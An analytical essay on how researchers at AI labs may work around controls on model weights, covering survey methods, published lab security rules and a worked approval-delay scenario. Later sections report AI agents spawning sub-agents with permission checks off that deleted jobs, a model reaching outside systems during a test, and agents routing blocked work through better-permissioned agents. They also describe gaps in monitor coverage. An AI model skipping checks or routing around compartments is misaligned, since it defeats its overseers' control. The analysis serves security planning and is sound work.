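Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, tested whether people would admit to cheating. Their final analysis covered 6,152 paid online participants, who took a survey that included one of two dice games with a $2 bonus for winning. In one game, players privately predicted a roll and then reported whether they were right, so nobody could catch an individual cheat. Because only one player in six should have won, Höglinger and Jann could estimate that about 25% had cheated. When asked directly, only about 10% of these cheats admitted it.

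In the other game, players had to roll a six, and the computer could record the result. About 5% cheated, and about 70% of the cheaters admitted it. The difference between the games suggests that people are more honest about behaviour they think somebody can verify. If so, surveys will miss many of the workarounds that telemetry misses. But people who cheat when somebody could check may be unusually open about it, or may have misunderstood the rules.

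*Randomised response* is meant to make honesty safer by adding chance answers. Suppose a company asks 200 researchers whether they have opened an unapproved copy of a checkpoint in the past month. Each researcher first tosses two coins in private. Anyone who gets two heads answers yes regardless of the truth, and everyone else answers truthfully. Each person therefore has a probability of 0.75 of answering truthfully and 0.25 of having to say yes, so:

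share who say yes = 0.25 + 0.75 × true rate

If 40% say yes, the estimated true rate is (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 20%. Of the 80 people who said yes, about 40 would have opened a copy, and the other 40 would have said yes only because of the coins. A manager who saw one person's yes could not tell which group that person was in.

This protection makes the estimate less precise. The *standard error*, which measures how far the estimate is likely to be from the true rate by chance, is √(0.40 × 0.60 / 200) / 0.75, or about 4.6 percentage points. If all 200 people answered a direct question honestly, it would be √(0.20 × 0.80 / 200), or about 2.8 points. To match that precision with randomised response, the company would need about 530 respondents, which is more researchers than many laboratories employ.

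The method also fails if people ignore the coins. A nervous rule-breaker may prefer to say no, because a no still proves innocence if everyone follows the instructions. In the example, 30 of the 40 rule-breakers would have to answer truthfully. If those 30 all said no, only 50 of the 200 researchers would say yes, and the estimated rate would be zero. If some innocent people also said no when the coins required a yes, the estimate would be negative. Höglinger and Jann got a slightly negative estimate from a similar method in the game with recorded rolls.

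In their study, neither that method nor another standard version of randomised response was more accurate than direct questions. *Asking Sensitive Questions* (Wolter and Preisendörfer, 2013) reports interviews with 552 people whom German courts had convicted of minor offences. Randomised response did not lead more of them to admit it than direct questions did. However, *Controlling social desirability bias* cites a comprehensive meta-analysis that favoured randomised response over direct questions.

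A newer version pairs a sensitive question with a harmless one, such as whether the person's mother was born in January or February, and asks only whether the two answers are the same. With this version, almost 30% of the cheats in the private game admitted cheating. But 11% to 12% of honest players across the two games also appeared to confess, probably because some misunderstood the instructions or answered carelessly. In the game with recorded rolls, this made the estimated cheating rate about 8 percentage points too high, so a company can't assume that the method with the highest figure is the most accurate.

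### Indirect signs in telemetry

Telemetry misses workarounds on systems it does not cover, but it can show that people have stopped using approved systems or are struggling with them.

| Sign | Possible problem | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned requests | The researcher found another way | The researcher no longer needed the answer |
| Long approval delays | People have a reason to avoid the process | A few requests needed careful review |
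| Repeated denials | The rule does not fit the work | One faulty program keeps retrying |
| Many security exceptions | The rule does not fit the work | Staff are asking permission instead of using workarounds |
| A sudden fall in use of an approved system | Work has moved to an unapproved one | A project has ended |

These figures can also improve because workarounds have become more common. Suppose a laboratory receives 100 access requests a month, of which 80 take two hours and 20 take three days. The average wait is 16 hours. If the people with the 20 slow requests stop making them and use stray copies instead, the average falls to two hours, even though the process hasn't changed. The laboratory should watch the number of requests as well as the wait, and compare both with the amount of research under way.

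*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) concludes, with moderate confidence, that workload and conflicting rules affect security but that technical measurements do not detect them. A fall in requests can show a laboratory which team to talk to, but the team will have to explain why requests fell.

### Monitoring, trust and small teams

Monitoring can change the behaviour it is supposed to measure. Some Norwegian clinicians did not open relevant records because the system would log the access, and staff at Los Alamos became afraid to report problems after officials punished people for reporting them. A researcher who expects a manager to question every unusual request may likewise stop making them, which would make the logs look cleaner but leave the company knowing less.

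A company can check whether monitoring is discouraging reports by measuring what share of the problems found by a scan had already been reported by staff. If a scan finds 30 stray checkpoint copies and staff had already reported 12 of them, the share is 40%. A fall in that share after a disciplinary case would suggest that staff had become afraid to report. The total number of reports is harder to interpret, because it can rise when staff make more mistakes or when they trust the company more.

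In small, specialised teams, an anonymous survey can still reveal what individuals said. The questionnaire in *Demographic Patterns in Cybersecurity Culture* (2026), written for a global organisation, includes questions about employees' contracts, working hours, recruitment, gender and whether they manage others. In a team of six interpretability researchers, two such answers could identify someone. Even without these questions, if all six admit to a workaround, anyone who sees the team's result knows that each of them did.

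Pooling teams can also fail to hide a small team's answers. If a laboratory reports that 8 of 40 people in a department used a workaround, and separately that 5 of the 36 outside its newest team did, anyone can subtract to find that 3 of the 4 people in that team did. Randomised response would protect the individuals, but with six respondents and the same 40% saying yes, the standard error would be about 27 percentage points, too large to be useful.

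Small groups also limit what a careful analyst can learn. *When technology is not enough* (2025), a pilot survey at an industrial company, lists many comparisons between groups of employees that its researchers could not compute. A laboratory will often have to accept less detailed results than its managers want.

### A measurement plan for a research laboratory

A laboratory with about 400 researchers could start by having an outside university group interview 30 of them from different teams and observe ten volunteers at work for a day or two. The interviewers should ask about the last time a security control delayed the person, since people describe specific events more reliably than habits. The observers should watch at least one debugging session and one period just before a deadline.

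The same group would then use what it learned to write a short anonymous survey for all 400 researchers, repeated every six months. Each question should be about a specific action in the past four weeks, such as opening a checkpoint outside the protected environment. The answer choices should include waiting and dropping the analysis, which some earlier surveys left out. Direct questions seem better than randomised response, which needs more people and has not reliably produced more honest answers. The group should not publish results for fewer than 20 people, and should check that nobody can work them out by subtracting one published figure from another.

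Meanwhile, the laboratory's security team would record weekly totals for the five signs in the table above and regularly scan ordinary servers for stray checkpoints. Some volunteers could let the outside group combine their logs with their own descriptions of what they did. *Out of the Loop*, by Wash, Rader and colleagues, combined interviews, survey answers and computer logs from the same 37 Windows users. *TrustmeWatcher* (2026) describes a study that recorded 17 office workers' computer activity and asked them about their current state during the day. A laboratory could similarly ask volunteers, soon after they abandoned a request, what they did next.

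Combining two methods can also give a rough estimate of what both missed. Suppose the scan finds 30 stray copies and staff report 20, with 12 copies on both lists. The scan found 12 of the 20 reported copies, or 60%. If it found the same share of all copies, the total would be 30 / 0.60 = 50, and 12 of those would be on neither list. But researchers may be more likely to report copies that they expect a scan to find, as the dice games suggest. The scan's true success rate would then be below 60% and the total above 50.

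The outside group should keep the interview notes, survey answers and volunteers' logs, and give the laboratory only pooled results. The security team could still investigate suspected theft using its own records, but managers could not use the research to discipline anyone. Participants need to know the limits of this promise before they speak. If an interviewer learns that a copy of a checkpoint is still exposed, someone has to remove it quickly, and its location may reveal who made it. The laboratory should therefore agree in advance not to punish people for copies it discovers this way, unless there is separate evidence of theft.

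Once the laboratory has a baseline, it could test a change such as faster approvals on a randomly chosen half of its teams for three months. It could then compare the number of stray copies and abandoned requests in the two halves before extending the change to everyone. With perhaps 20 teams in each half, only a large effect would stand out from ordinary variation, and teams that share files could affect one another's results.

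## What AI laboratories require of staff who use model weights

AI companies have published a good deal about their rules for accessing model weights, but very little about how staff behave under them. The rules show where friction is likely. But a rule requiring a second approver for every request, for example, doesn't show how long staff wait for approval or whether the approver reads the request.

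### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report on model weights defined five security levels, based on the strongest attackers a company could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers a company should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organised criminals and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' top-priority operations |

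RAND arrived at these levels by listing 38 ways to attack and estimating how feasible each would be, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

Companies don't publish which level they have reached. In the May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart guessed that most leading AI companies were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, that a few might have begun level 4, and that some were much further behind.

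### The draft standard for level 5

Thiergart co-leads the task force that wrote the draft SL5 standard, which is dated March 2026 and came out in May. The draft's acknowledgements include security chiefs or their deputies from OpenAI and Anthropic and a former security chief of Google DeepMind, though they do not necessarily endorse all of it.

In the 2025 talk, Thiergart had argued that AI companies could not simply copy the rules for government secrets, because official security clearances take too long, engineers would refuse to move to data centres in the desert, and the extreme compartmentalisation typical of secret programmes would bring "prohibitive productivity costs". The draft tries to avoid all of these problems.

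Thiergart and colleagues propose five sensitivity levels for staff, with private background checks instead of government clearances. Companies would repeat the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. From the third level up, employees would have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. People at the fifth level, called custodians, would also accept restrictions on what they do after leaving the company. At least one custodian would have to take part in every two-party authorization involving the weights.

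Engineers could stay in cities such as San Francisco, because encrypted links would connect secure offices there to the data centres. The offices would have no wireless devices and, where safety codes allow, no windows. Researchers could reach the protected network only from these offices, so they could not check on an experiment from home.

The draft limits its strict rule on signed code to the weight enclaves so that research can keep moving. In a larger protected network around the enclaves, researchers could test new code without a full human review, in confined environments with few privileges. The draft predicts that AI models will write and run many experiments there.

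This helps some researchers much more than others. Work that needs direct access to the weights would stay in the enclaves, under the strictest rules. That includes debugging, which delays disrupt more than any other work.

The rules for entering the secure rooms may be a bigger obstacle. Custodians could enter without an escort, but everyone else, including staff at the fourth sensitivity level, would need a custodian with them continuously. At least two authorised people would have to be present at all times. Read literally, these rules also cover the outer network, because people can use it only from these rooms. A company would then have to assign custodians to escort researchers or make most researchers custodians. The second option is easier, but it would enlarge the group that the standard is meant to keep small, much as the NSA kept approving more data transfer agents.

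Moving data could also be slow. Any transfer out of an enclave that exceeds the bandwidth limit would have to travel on encrypted removable media. Incoming data would wait in a separate staging area for automatic screening, and people would review whatever the software flagged. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to detect malicious training data reliably. A false alarm might therefore leave a researcher who wants a new public dataset waiting for a reviewer. The draft is a first version, and Thiergart and colleagues ask for evidence that would change its requirements.

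### Anthropic's controls in 2025

In May 2025, Anthropic began applying a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, which included more than 100 security controls. ASL-3 belongs to a separate scale from RAND's levels, which have similar names.

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who wants access to model weights must sign in with a security key and write a justification, and a second person must approve the request when it is made. Access expires automatically after a limited period. Most of the friction probably comes from writing the justification and waiting for the approver, though Anthropic does not give a typical waiting time.

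Anthropic also introduced software allowlisting on employees' devices, which limits the unapproved tools researchers can install on work laptops. Its egress controls were still preliminary, and it expected to tighten them until a thief could hardly remove a model before someone noticed. Setting the egress limits had already forced the company to find out how data was leaving its systems. Google had a similar experience when it looked for programs that its new network would break.

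Anthropic used Claude to help review routine code changes and reported, without giving figures, that the stricter review had not significantly slowed its engineers. Its plans included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls". Exceptions therefore existed, but "bypasses" could mean either workarounds by staff or technical gaps that the security team had approved.

### The hardening of 2026

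Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in February 2026, describes more specific controls. Only approved company devices can sign in to systems that contain weights. People with privileged cloud accounts must sign in again every hour, about as often as users of the Karlsruhe supercomputers must enter a code. Anthropic also uses technical controls to prevent anyone from saving weights outside its protected systems.

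The storage control matters most for the researcher in the opening example. If it works everywhere, the teammate could not have left a checkpoint on an ordinary server. But outsiders cannot tell how complete it is. Anthropic's next risk report, in August, listed ten controls for protecting weights and attached caveats to six. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the caveats and did not identify the six controls.

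In April 2026, between the two reports, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen the company's defences. Where necessary, this took priority over other work, including research. The company reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems containing weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and some researchers left model training for a time to work on security and safeguards. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and Anthropic reported that most had done so by early summer.

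Security was the primary task of the people involved during those months, which probably made it easier to remove old permissions and retire shared services that colleagues still liked. Keeping permissions from building up again is harder once the same people are back on research deadlines. Anthropic has not published how many accounts had standing access before or after the change.

### Which insiders ASL-3 covers

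Anthropic revised its safety policy on 14 May 2025 (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026, change log), about a week before it activated ASL-3. The revised standard still listed "internal employees" among the attackers it was meant to stop, but a footnote limited this to "basic" insiders, defined as people without any access to systems that process model weights. The standard did not cover "sophisticated" insiders, who included anyone with lasting access to those systems or the ability to request temporary access.

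Critics objected that Anthropic's security standard excluded the employees who could most easily steal the weights, and that the company had lowered the standard just before having to meet it. Others replied that a theft outside the standard's scope was still unacceptable, and that Anthropic would treat it as a security incident. Anthropic promised to strengthen its protections against insiders as it prepared for higher levels. In its February 2026 report, the company said that stopping sophisticated insiders would take more investment in security than it had yet made.

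The critics are right that Anthropic does not claim, in its standard, that its controls would stop employees with access who are determined to steal model weights. These employees are still subject to two-party authorization.

A company cannot leave researchers' workarounds out of its security planning just because it has left out malicious researchers. A workaround can leave a stray checkpoint where a criminal group could find it, and ASL-3 is supposed to stop such groups.

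### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Most public information about OpenAI's 2025 rules comes from the Financial Times. According to The Decoder, OpenAI kept internal systems offline unless someone had explicitly approved internet access. It also gave employees access only to projects for which they had clearance, a practice known as "information tenting". People developing the o1 model could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access.

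City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that tenting frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. This is one of the few public reports of friction inside an AI company, but it is second-hand and does not give the number of teams affected or the length of the delays. It also does not show that anyone broke a rule, since frustrated employees may complain but still comply, as some NERSC users did.

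OpenAI tightened its rules again in August 2026, after an unreleased model had reached outside systems during a security test. It restricted network access and permissions across its research systems and paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains models using rewards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI meant these changes to contain models, but its researchers have to work within them too.

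OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power the monitored work needs. If a team's experiments occupy 100 chips, monitoring them takes about 20 more, which other researchers cannot use. The company also halts a process if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert about it is false. This limits the damage from a real problem, but a researcher whose experiment is about to stop has a strong reason to decide that the alert is false.

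Google DeepMind's public Frontier Safety Framework recommends security levels for models with particular dangerous capabilities. Its February 2025 version used RAND's levels and recommended a higher level for models that could automate AI research than for those that could help people make biological weapons. These levels are targets for protecting a model and do not describe how a researcher requests a checkpoint. DeepMind is part of Google, so its staff presumably also use Google's security keys and context-aware access.

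### Direct evidence from inside the companies

In the 2025 talk, Thiergart said that AI companies sometimes still stored weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, and expected the companies to move the weights into data centres. The remark suggests that copies were fairly easy to make, but not that researchers were using workarounds, because their employers may have allowed this storage. Thiergart did not name the companies or say whether the copies were of their most capable models.

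Better evidence comes from how Anthropic's staff supervise AI agents. Claude Code usually asks its user to approve any command not on the user's list of permitted commands. Anthropic found this check weak even against simple attempts to disguise a harmful command as a relevant one, probably because people become less careful when almost every command they review is harmless. Most users had also set the tool to make code changes and run simple commands without asking. This shows AI company staff responding to frequent prompts much as other people respond to browser warnings, although it was not a workaround, since they were free to choose these settings.

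People who approve requests for weights may be less prone to this, because these requests are rarer and come from a colleague who has given a written reason.

The August risk report describes an incident on a cluster with very sensitive resources, where an employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many jobs. ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic discovered the agents because of the deletion, not through its monitoring. Anthropic thinks the agent that deleted the jobs was trying to delete only its own, but has no record to confirm this.

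Nothing published suggests that the employee meant to avoid a control. The instructions had stayed in place after they stopped serving any purpose, like an exception that nobody closes. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks. However, its monitoring still does not cover all employees or all use of such clusters, according to a passage quoted by thezvi (2026) in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

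Reviewers at Anthropic also dismissed some valid warnings as false alarms. They were checking the exercises used to train models, not access to weights, and the warnings came from automated monitors that had flagged some exercises a model could pass by cheating. By spring 2026 the company was producing exercises faster than it could vet them, and it later said some flawed ones had stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic did not explain why reviewers dismissed the warnings. Overload is a plausible cause, but some warnings may have been hard to judge. The company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning, which may reduce careless dismissals but will also make each review take longer.

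The clearest rule-breaking involved the contractors who used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. They had access for several weeks, including about two weeks with Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026 and cut off the access within 90 minutes, The Next Web reports. SiliconANGLE (2026) described a group that used a contractor's credentials to reach the same model that month and used it regularly, though not for cybersecurity. This may have been the same episode. In both accounts, people outside the company used a model without obtaining its weights, so the accounts provide little evidence about researchers who have legitimate access to checkpoints.

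### What the companies have not published

None of the three companies appears to have published a workaround rate for staff who use model weights, or figures on how many people can request access, how long approval takes, how often approvers refuse and how many stray checkpoints searches have found. Without these figures, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has few workarounds or has failed to notice them. The second possibility is hard to dismiss because the contractors and the unmonitored agents were both discovered by chance.

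The companies probably have some of these numbers already. Anthropic's system for approving access could record when each request arrives and when someone grants it, and in 2025 the company planned to better measure how quickly it resolves exceptions. Anthropic has good reason to keep the location of a security gap secret, since a thief could use it. Publishing a typical approval time would help a thief far less, and would give outsiders a first idea of how much friction researchers face.

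## Predictions for machine learning researchers

AI companies don't publish how often their staff work around security, so we have to forecast their researchers' behavior mainly from other occupations. The main cause may well be the same. Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy security chief, wrote in *Zero risk isn't the job* that people get around security because the approved route is slow. Clinton was discussing unapproved AI tools at companies in general, not access to weights.

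Some of the most likely responses to weight-access rules don't break any rules, so a company that counted only violations would miss most of them. Researchers may keep access for longer than a task needs, ask a colleague who already has access for help, or study a smaller model. They may also take measurements, rather than weights, out of the protected environment, or drop the experiment.

The table gives predictions for six controls, with confidence levels based on judgement rather than calculation. "High" confidence means at least an 80% chance of being right, "moderate" means 60% to 80%, and "low" means only slightly better than even.

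| Control | Expected response | Confidence | Result that would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of standing access | Researchers request the longest access on offer and renew it in case they need it | High | Most researchers give up access within a day of last using it |
| Two-party authorization | Teammates approve one another's frequent requests with little checking | High | Approvers catch at least 80% of deliberately faulty test requests, even in busy weeks |
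| Egress control | Researchers keep unregistered copies of data derived from the model on ordinary servers | Moderate | Repeated scans find almost none |
| Software allowlisting | Experiments move to smaller or public models | Moderate | The share of experiments on restricted models does not fall |
| Compartmentalisation | Researchers ask cleared colleagues to run analyses or describe results | High | Cleared staff say anonymously that they hardly ever do this |
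| Network isolation | More and more people get permission to transfer data | Moderate | The number stays flat for a year |
| Network isolation | Researchers drop work that needs outside data or tools | Low | Isolated teams complete as large a share of their planned experiments as other teams |

### The evidence behind the predictions

If a request for access takes four hours to approve, a researcher who gives up access on Tuesday and needs it again on Thursday has to wait another four hours, whereas keeping it takes no effort. Bartsch's *Exploring twisted paths* linked poor procedures for changing permissions to non-compliance and to *over-entitlement*, or having more access than the job requires. Automatic expiry stops old permissions from piling up, so over-entitlement would instead take the form of long grants and routine renewals. This is not a workaround if the rules allow it, but it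 would let a thief who took over the researcher's account reach the weights on almost any day.

Borrowed logins should be much rarer among AI researchers than at the energy company or in hospitals. Anyone can tell a colleague a password in seconds, but a researcher lending a login would have to hand over a security key and probably an approved laptop too.

The closest evidence on two-party authorization from an AI company concerns commands proposed by AI agents. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude Code users approved about 93% of its permission prompts and paid less attention to each prompt as the number grew. The approval rate could be reasonable if most of the commands were harmless, but the decline in attention is worrying. Colleagues also have a social reason to approve, since a researcher who turns down a teammate may later need that teammate's approval.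 Careless approval is less certain for rare requests, such as copying a checkpoint out of the protected environment, because someone who sees one of these a month has time to read it.

Egress control will push researchers towards moving derived data instead of weights. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues encourages this by recommending that staff combine results or extract only the necessary information inside a weight enclave before sending anything out. But derived data can be larger than the model. Interpretability researchers often study *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. If a model produces 10,000 two-byte numbers at each of 100 stages of its calculation for every token, that makes 2 megabytes per token, or 2 terabytes for a million tokens, which is twice the size of the one-terabyte model in the earlier example. Sending that data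 out at one megabyte per second would take 23 days.

Researchers would have to export small extracts, and someone who has waited a day for an extract will be reluctant to delete it. Employees at the energy company similarly kept working copies of files on their laptops when the secure connection was unreliable. A stray extract is much less dangerous than a stray checkpoint, but the draft still treats a model's outputs as critical assets that an attacker could use to reverse engineer the model or *distil* it (train another model to imitate it).

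Software allowlisting especially burdens researchers who write a new program for each experiment. Under the draft, lower-risk models could run outside the weight enclaves, where the rules on code are looser, so moving an experiment to one of them would be legitimate and good for security. However, the results might not apply to the restricted model. Closed models are on average more capable than those with public weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and some behaviour may appear only in more capable models. thezvi reported in August 2026 that Anthropic had a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that it would use only internally. A team can use a public model to develop a method, but must still test it on the model it wants to understand. The evidence that researchers would switch to lower-risk models is indirect and comes mostly from employees who chose whichever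 tool let them get on with their work.

Compartmentalisation gives researchers a reason to ask someone with clearance. One person told the Financial Times that when OpenAI introduced project-by-project clearances, "you either had everything or nothing." SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that more people later got access to the particular things they needed. *How users bypass access control* studied 118 people's experiences of permissions at a multinational company, and warned that security decision-makers often cannot see the problems permissions cause. There were also 118 interviews at the energy company, so this paper may be another analysis of the same interviews and not independent support.

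If a cleared colleague runs the analysis for someone else, the log records an authorised person doing permitted work. The company can't tell who wanted the result, and the colleague may not understand the question well enough to notice that the analysis is unnecessary or risky.

Network isolation does not remove the need to move files. The NSA tried to reduce its number of data transfer agents but kept approving more, and an AI company would face the same pressure to approve more whenever a team wanted a new dataset. It is harder to predict how often controls would lead researchers to drop experiments, because dropped experiments leave little trace. A team that drops an experiment looks compliant in the logs, even if the experiment would have shown that a model was unsafe. The Norwegian clinicians who avoided opening logged records show that a control can suppress legitimate work, but not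 how often this would happen in research.

### A week with a four-hour approval delay

Suppose a team wants to find out which activations change when a model recognises that it is being tested. The team has to report at 17:00 on Friday and expects to need 20 checks on a checkpoint. Each check takes an hour, including interpretation, and its result determines the next check. The team works from 9:00 to 17:00, and every check needs a new approval, which takes four working hours.

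On Monday the team requests access at 9:00, receives it at 13:00 and finishes the first check at 14:00. It immediately requests access for the second check but does not receive it until 10:00 on Tuesday. By early Wednesday afternoon the team has finished four checks, and by Friday at 17:00 it has finished eight.

The temptations grow during the week. On Tuesday someone asks for a week's access instead of an hour's. On Wednesday a colleague on another project, who already has access, offers to run two checks as a favour. On Thursday the team considers switching to a smaller model that needs no approval. By Friday the team can report on an incomplete investigation, drop the question, or open a stray copy of the checkpoint if it knows of one.

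The company could reduce the delay in three ways. It could let the team request four checks at a time. It could approve certain types of task in advance, such as reading activations and exporting a small summary. Or it could provide a well-equipped secure environment, where one approval covers a week of work on the checkpoint but nobody can copy the checkpoint out.

| Arrangement | Approvals | Working hours for 20 checks | Finished | Hours a stray copy would save |
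|---|---|---|---|---|
| One approval per check | 20 | 100 | Wednesday of the third week | 80 |
| Five batches of four | 5 | 40 | Friday at 17:00 | 20 |
| 16 checks of a pre-approved type | 4 | 36 | Friday at 13:00 | 16 |
| One approval for a week in the secure environment | 1 | 24 | Wednesday at 17:00 | 4 |

The last column is a rough measure of the incentive to use a workaround, because the 20 checks would take 20 hours without approvals. It somewhat overstates the incentive because the team can do other work while it waits, though that work doesn't help the team meet Friday's deadline.

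Batching requires the least change, but it works only if the team can plan four checks before seeing the result of the first. Otherwise, the team may pad each batch with checks it probably won't need, giving the approver more to read. Pre-approval depends on how many checks fall under the approved task types. If only eight of the 20 qualified, the work would take 68 hours and miss the deadline by most of a week.

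The secure environment helps most. Even if awkward tools made each check take an hour and a half, the team would still finish at 11:00 on Friday. But researchers must also be able to change their code quickly. If the testing and signing required by the draft by Thiergart and colleagues took four hours for each changed program, the team would again need about 100 hours, even with only one approval for access.

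A week's access also gives anyone who steals the researcher's session more time to use it. Frequent sign-ins with a security key would reduce that risk and interrupt the team much less than a new four-hour wait.

### How far the comparison holds

AI researchers have good reasons to be more careful than the employees in earlier studies. Leaking a model would do far more damage than leaking most office files, and nobody could undo the leak. Researchers who understand this might behave like the construction workers who took great care with their passwords because the threats were obvious.

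Belief in the company's mission should help too, but it can also justify a workaround. A researcher who thinks a safety result is urgent has a better excuse for opening a stray checkpoint than one who only wants to finish work sooner. Employees at the energy company broke rules partly because they thought a missed deadline would hurt the company more than the security risk would.

Model weights are hard to take out of a company by accident because a terabyte is too large to email. Size offers much less protection inside the company, where a fast connection can move a terabyte in minutes, so checkpoints could still accumulate on ordinary servers unless something else prevents it.

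Monitoring probably encourages compliance. In the dice experiments, far fewer players cheated when the computer could record the roll, although the games also differed in other ways. If researchers know that the company logs every use of a checkpoint, they will probably be less willing to open one without permission. But the logs do not record conversations with cleared colleagues.

Other differences make workarounds more likely. AI researchers can write their own tools, and the studies of developers don't suggest that technical skill makes people patient with slow controls. Like scientists, they also expect open discussion and quick access to data.

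Competition puts pressure on managers as well as researchers. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the AI policy researcher Brundage noted that even fairly standard requirements, such as using a company phone, annoy employees. Brundage argued that no leading company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so none could accept a security measure that halved its research speed or drove its researchers to a rival. Managers under this pressure may tolerate minor workarounds, as managers at the energy company did.

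AI researchers will probably take weights out of protected environments much less often than clinicians borrow logins, because copying a model out is hard, conspicuous and obviously serious. Smaller workarounds, such as keeping an unregistered extract or approving a request without reading it, will probably be about as common as in other occupations. Each looks harmless at the time, so researchers may not think about how serious weight theft is. If anonymous surveys found that these smaller workarounds were also rare, that would suggest that monitoring and a sense of mission matter more than evidence from other workplaces implies.

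### AI agents and access requests

AI agents now do much of the work that these rules slow down. Clinton reported that by July 2026 an internal agent system was writing more than half of the code submitted for review at Anthropic. Agents can handle some of the waiting. An agent that needs a checkpoint can request it, work on something else for four hours and continue when the approval arrives, without getting frustrated or losing track of its work.

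However, agents also multiply requests. In an earlier example, 40 researchers each asked for access four times a day, and checking these requests properly took one person eight hours. If each researcher ran five agents that asked equally often, the agents would add 800 requests a day. At three minutes per request, the company would need five more full-time reviewers. It would probably either approve most requests automatically or give the agents broad, lasting permissions. This prediction is made with moderate confidence. It would be wrong if human reviewers still read most of the agents' requests for weights a year after agents became common.

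Broad permissions are already normal for some purposes. In May 2026 Anthropic said that it routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have rejected outright a year earlier. In its August account of its security work, it acknowledged that its use of agents had outgrown traditional methods of controlling and monitoring access.

Agents, like researchers, can also get help from colleagues with more permissions. Clinton describes an agent that Anthropic built to help with security incidents. It could read logs, post in company chat and draft documents, but it could not change code. In November 2025 Anthropic gave it a newer model and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent found the cause of the fault before any human arrived, then messaged a second agent that could write code to ask for a fix. A person reviewed the fix before it took effect,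 and Clinton considers the episode evidence that the controls worked.

That is fair, since the fix could not go live without review. But a compartment that keeps one agent away from the weights would achieve little if that agent could get another to run the analysis. Access rules therefore have to cover what agents may ask each other to do.

It can also be unclear who is responsible for an agent's actions. Clinton distinguishes an agent that has its own account with narrow permissions from one that uses the account of a person who supervises it directly. Between these cases, an agent can use a researcher's permissions on systems the researcher isn't watching. If it copies a checkpoint there, the log may show the researcher's name even though the researcher never decided to copy anything.

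Monitoring is also uneven. According to ai.rud.is, one of Anthropic's monitors sampled 25% of consequential actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that involved tool use. An unusual research agent might therefore have received far less scrutiny than a common one. By the end of August, Anthropic had expanded its monitoring to most other internal uses of agents based on its leading models.

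A company can reduce the number of decisions instead of hiring more reviewers. Anthropic cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84% by running it in a *sandbox*, a confined environment where it can work freely but has no network access by default. If the same approach removed 84% of the 800 requests in the example, 128 would remain, which one person could check in under six and a half hours. Access to weights may be harder to confine, but the well-equipped secure environment in the week-long scenario uses the same principle.

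### Whether enforcement makes willingness irrelevant

All these predictions assume that researchers can choose whether to follow security rules. Some specialists would rather remove that choice, because if nobody can take the weights out, it doesn't matter how tired, rushed or annoyed the researchers are.

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues relies on this argument for its last line of defence. Hardware would let data leave a weight enclave so slowly that stealing a model would be infeasible, even if the theft went unnoticed. Brundage makes a similar case, comparing well-protected weights to something kept in a deep vault. Approved requests and answers could pass in and out while the weights stayed inside, which would be enough for nearly all work with a model. Brundage wants governments and philanthropists to fund shared software that lets employees run and fine-tune models this way, so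 that each company doesn't have to develop its own.

This argument is strong where it applies, because a physical limit doesn't weaken late on a Friday afternoon the way an approver's attention does.

But the company would still need exceptions, and people would decide when to grant them. Under the draft, for example, a team with an urgent need to exceed the limit would ask to use an encrypted drive. The limit also works only if the model is much larger than the outputs researchers need to take out, and the draft calls for other controls where it is not. A team with 2 terabytes of activations might not meet that condition, and would have to analyse them inside the enclave, wait, or persuade somebody to raise the limit.

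Determined insiders could also get data out in other ways. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that current AI chips have no mechanism to stop someone from doing this by combining several operations that are each authorised on their own. Some secrets are also too small for a speed limit to matter. Thiergart pointed out that the idea behind an important advance may fit in a couple of lines of code, and Brundage noted that a person can remember such an idea and pass it on in a sentence or two. Brundage therefore recommends concentrating on weights and accepting that many of these ideas will leak.

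Enforcement also depends on managers. Brundage imagines a company adjusting the balance between security and convenience for each model. After months of complaints that the limit blocks legitimate work, a manager who is worried about a competitor could shift that balance towards convenience without any researcher breaking a rule. Making approved work fast would reduce the complaints and give the manager less reason to make that change.
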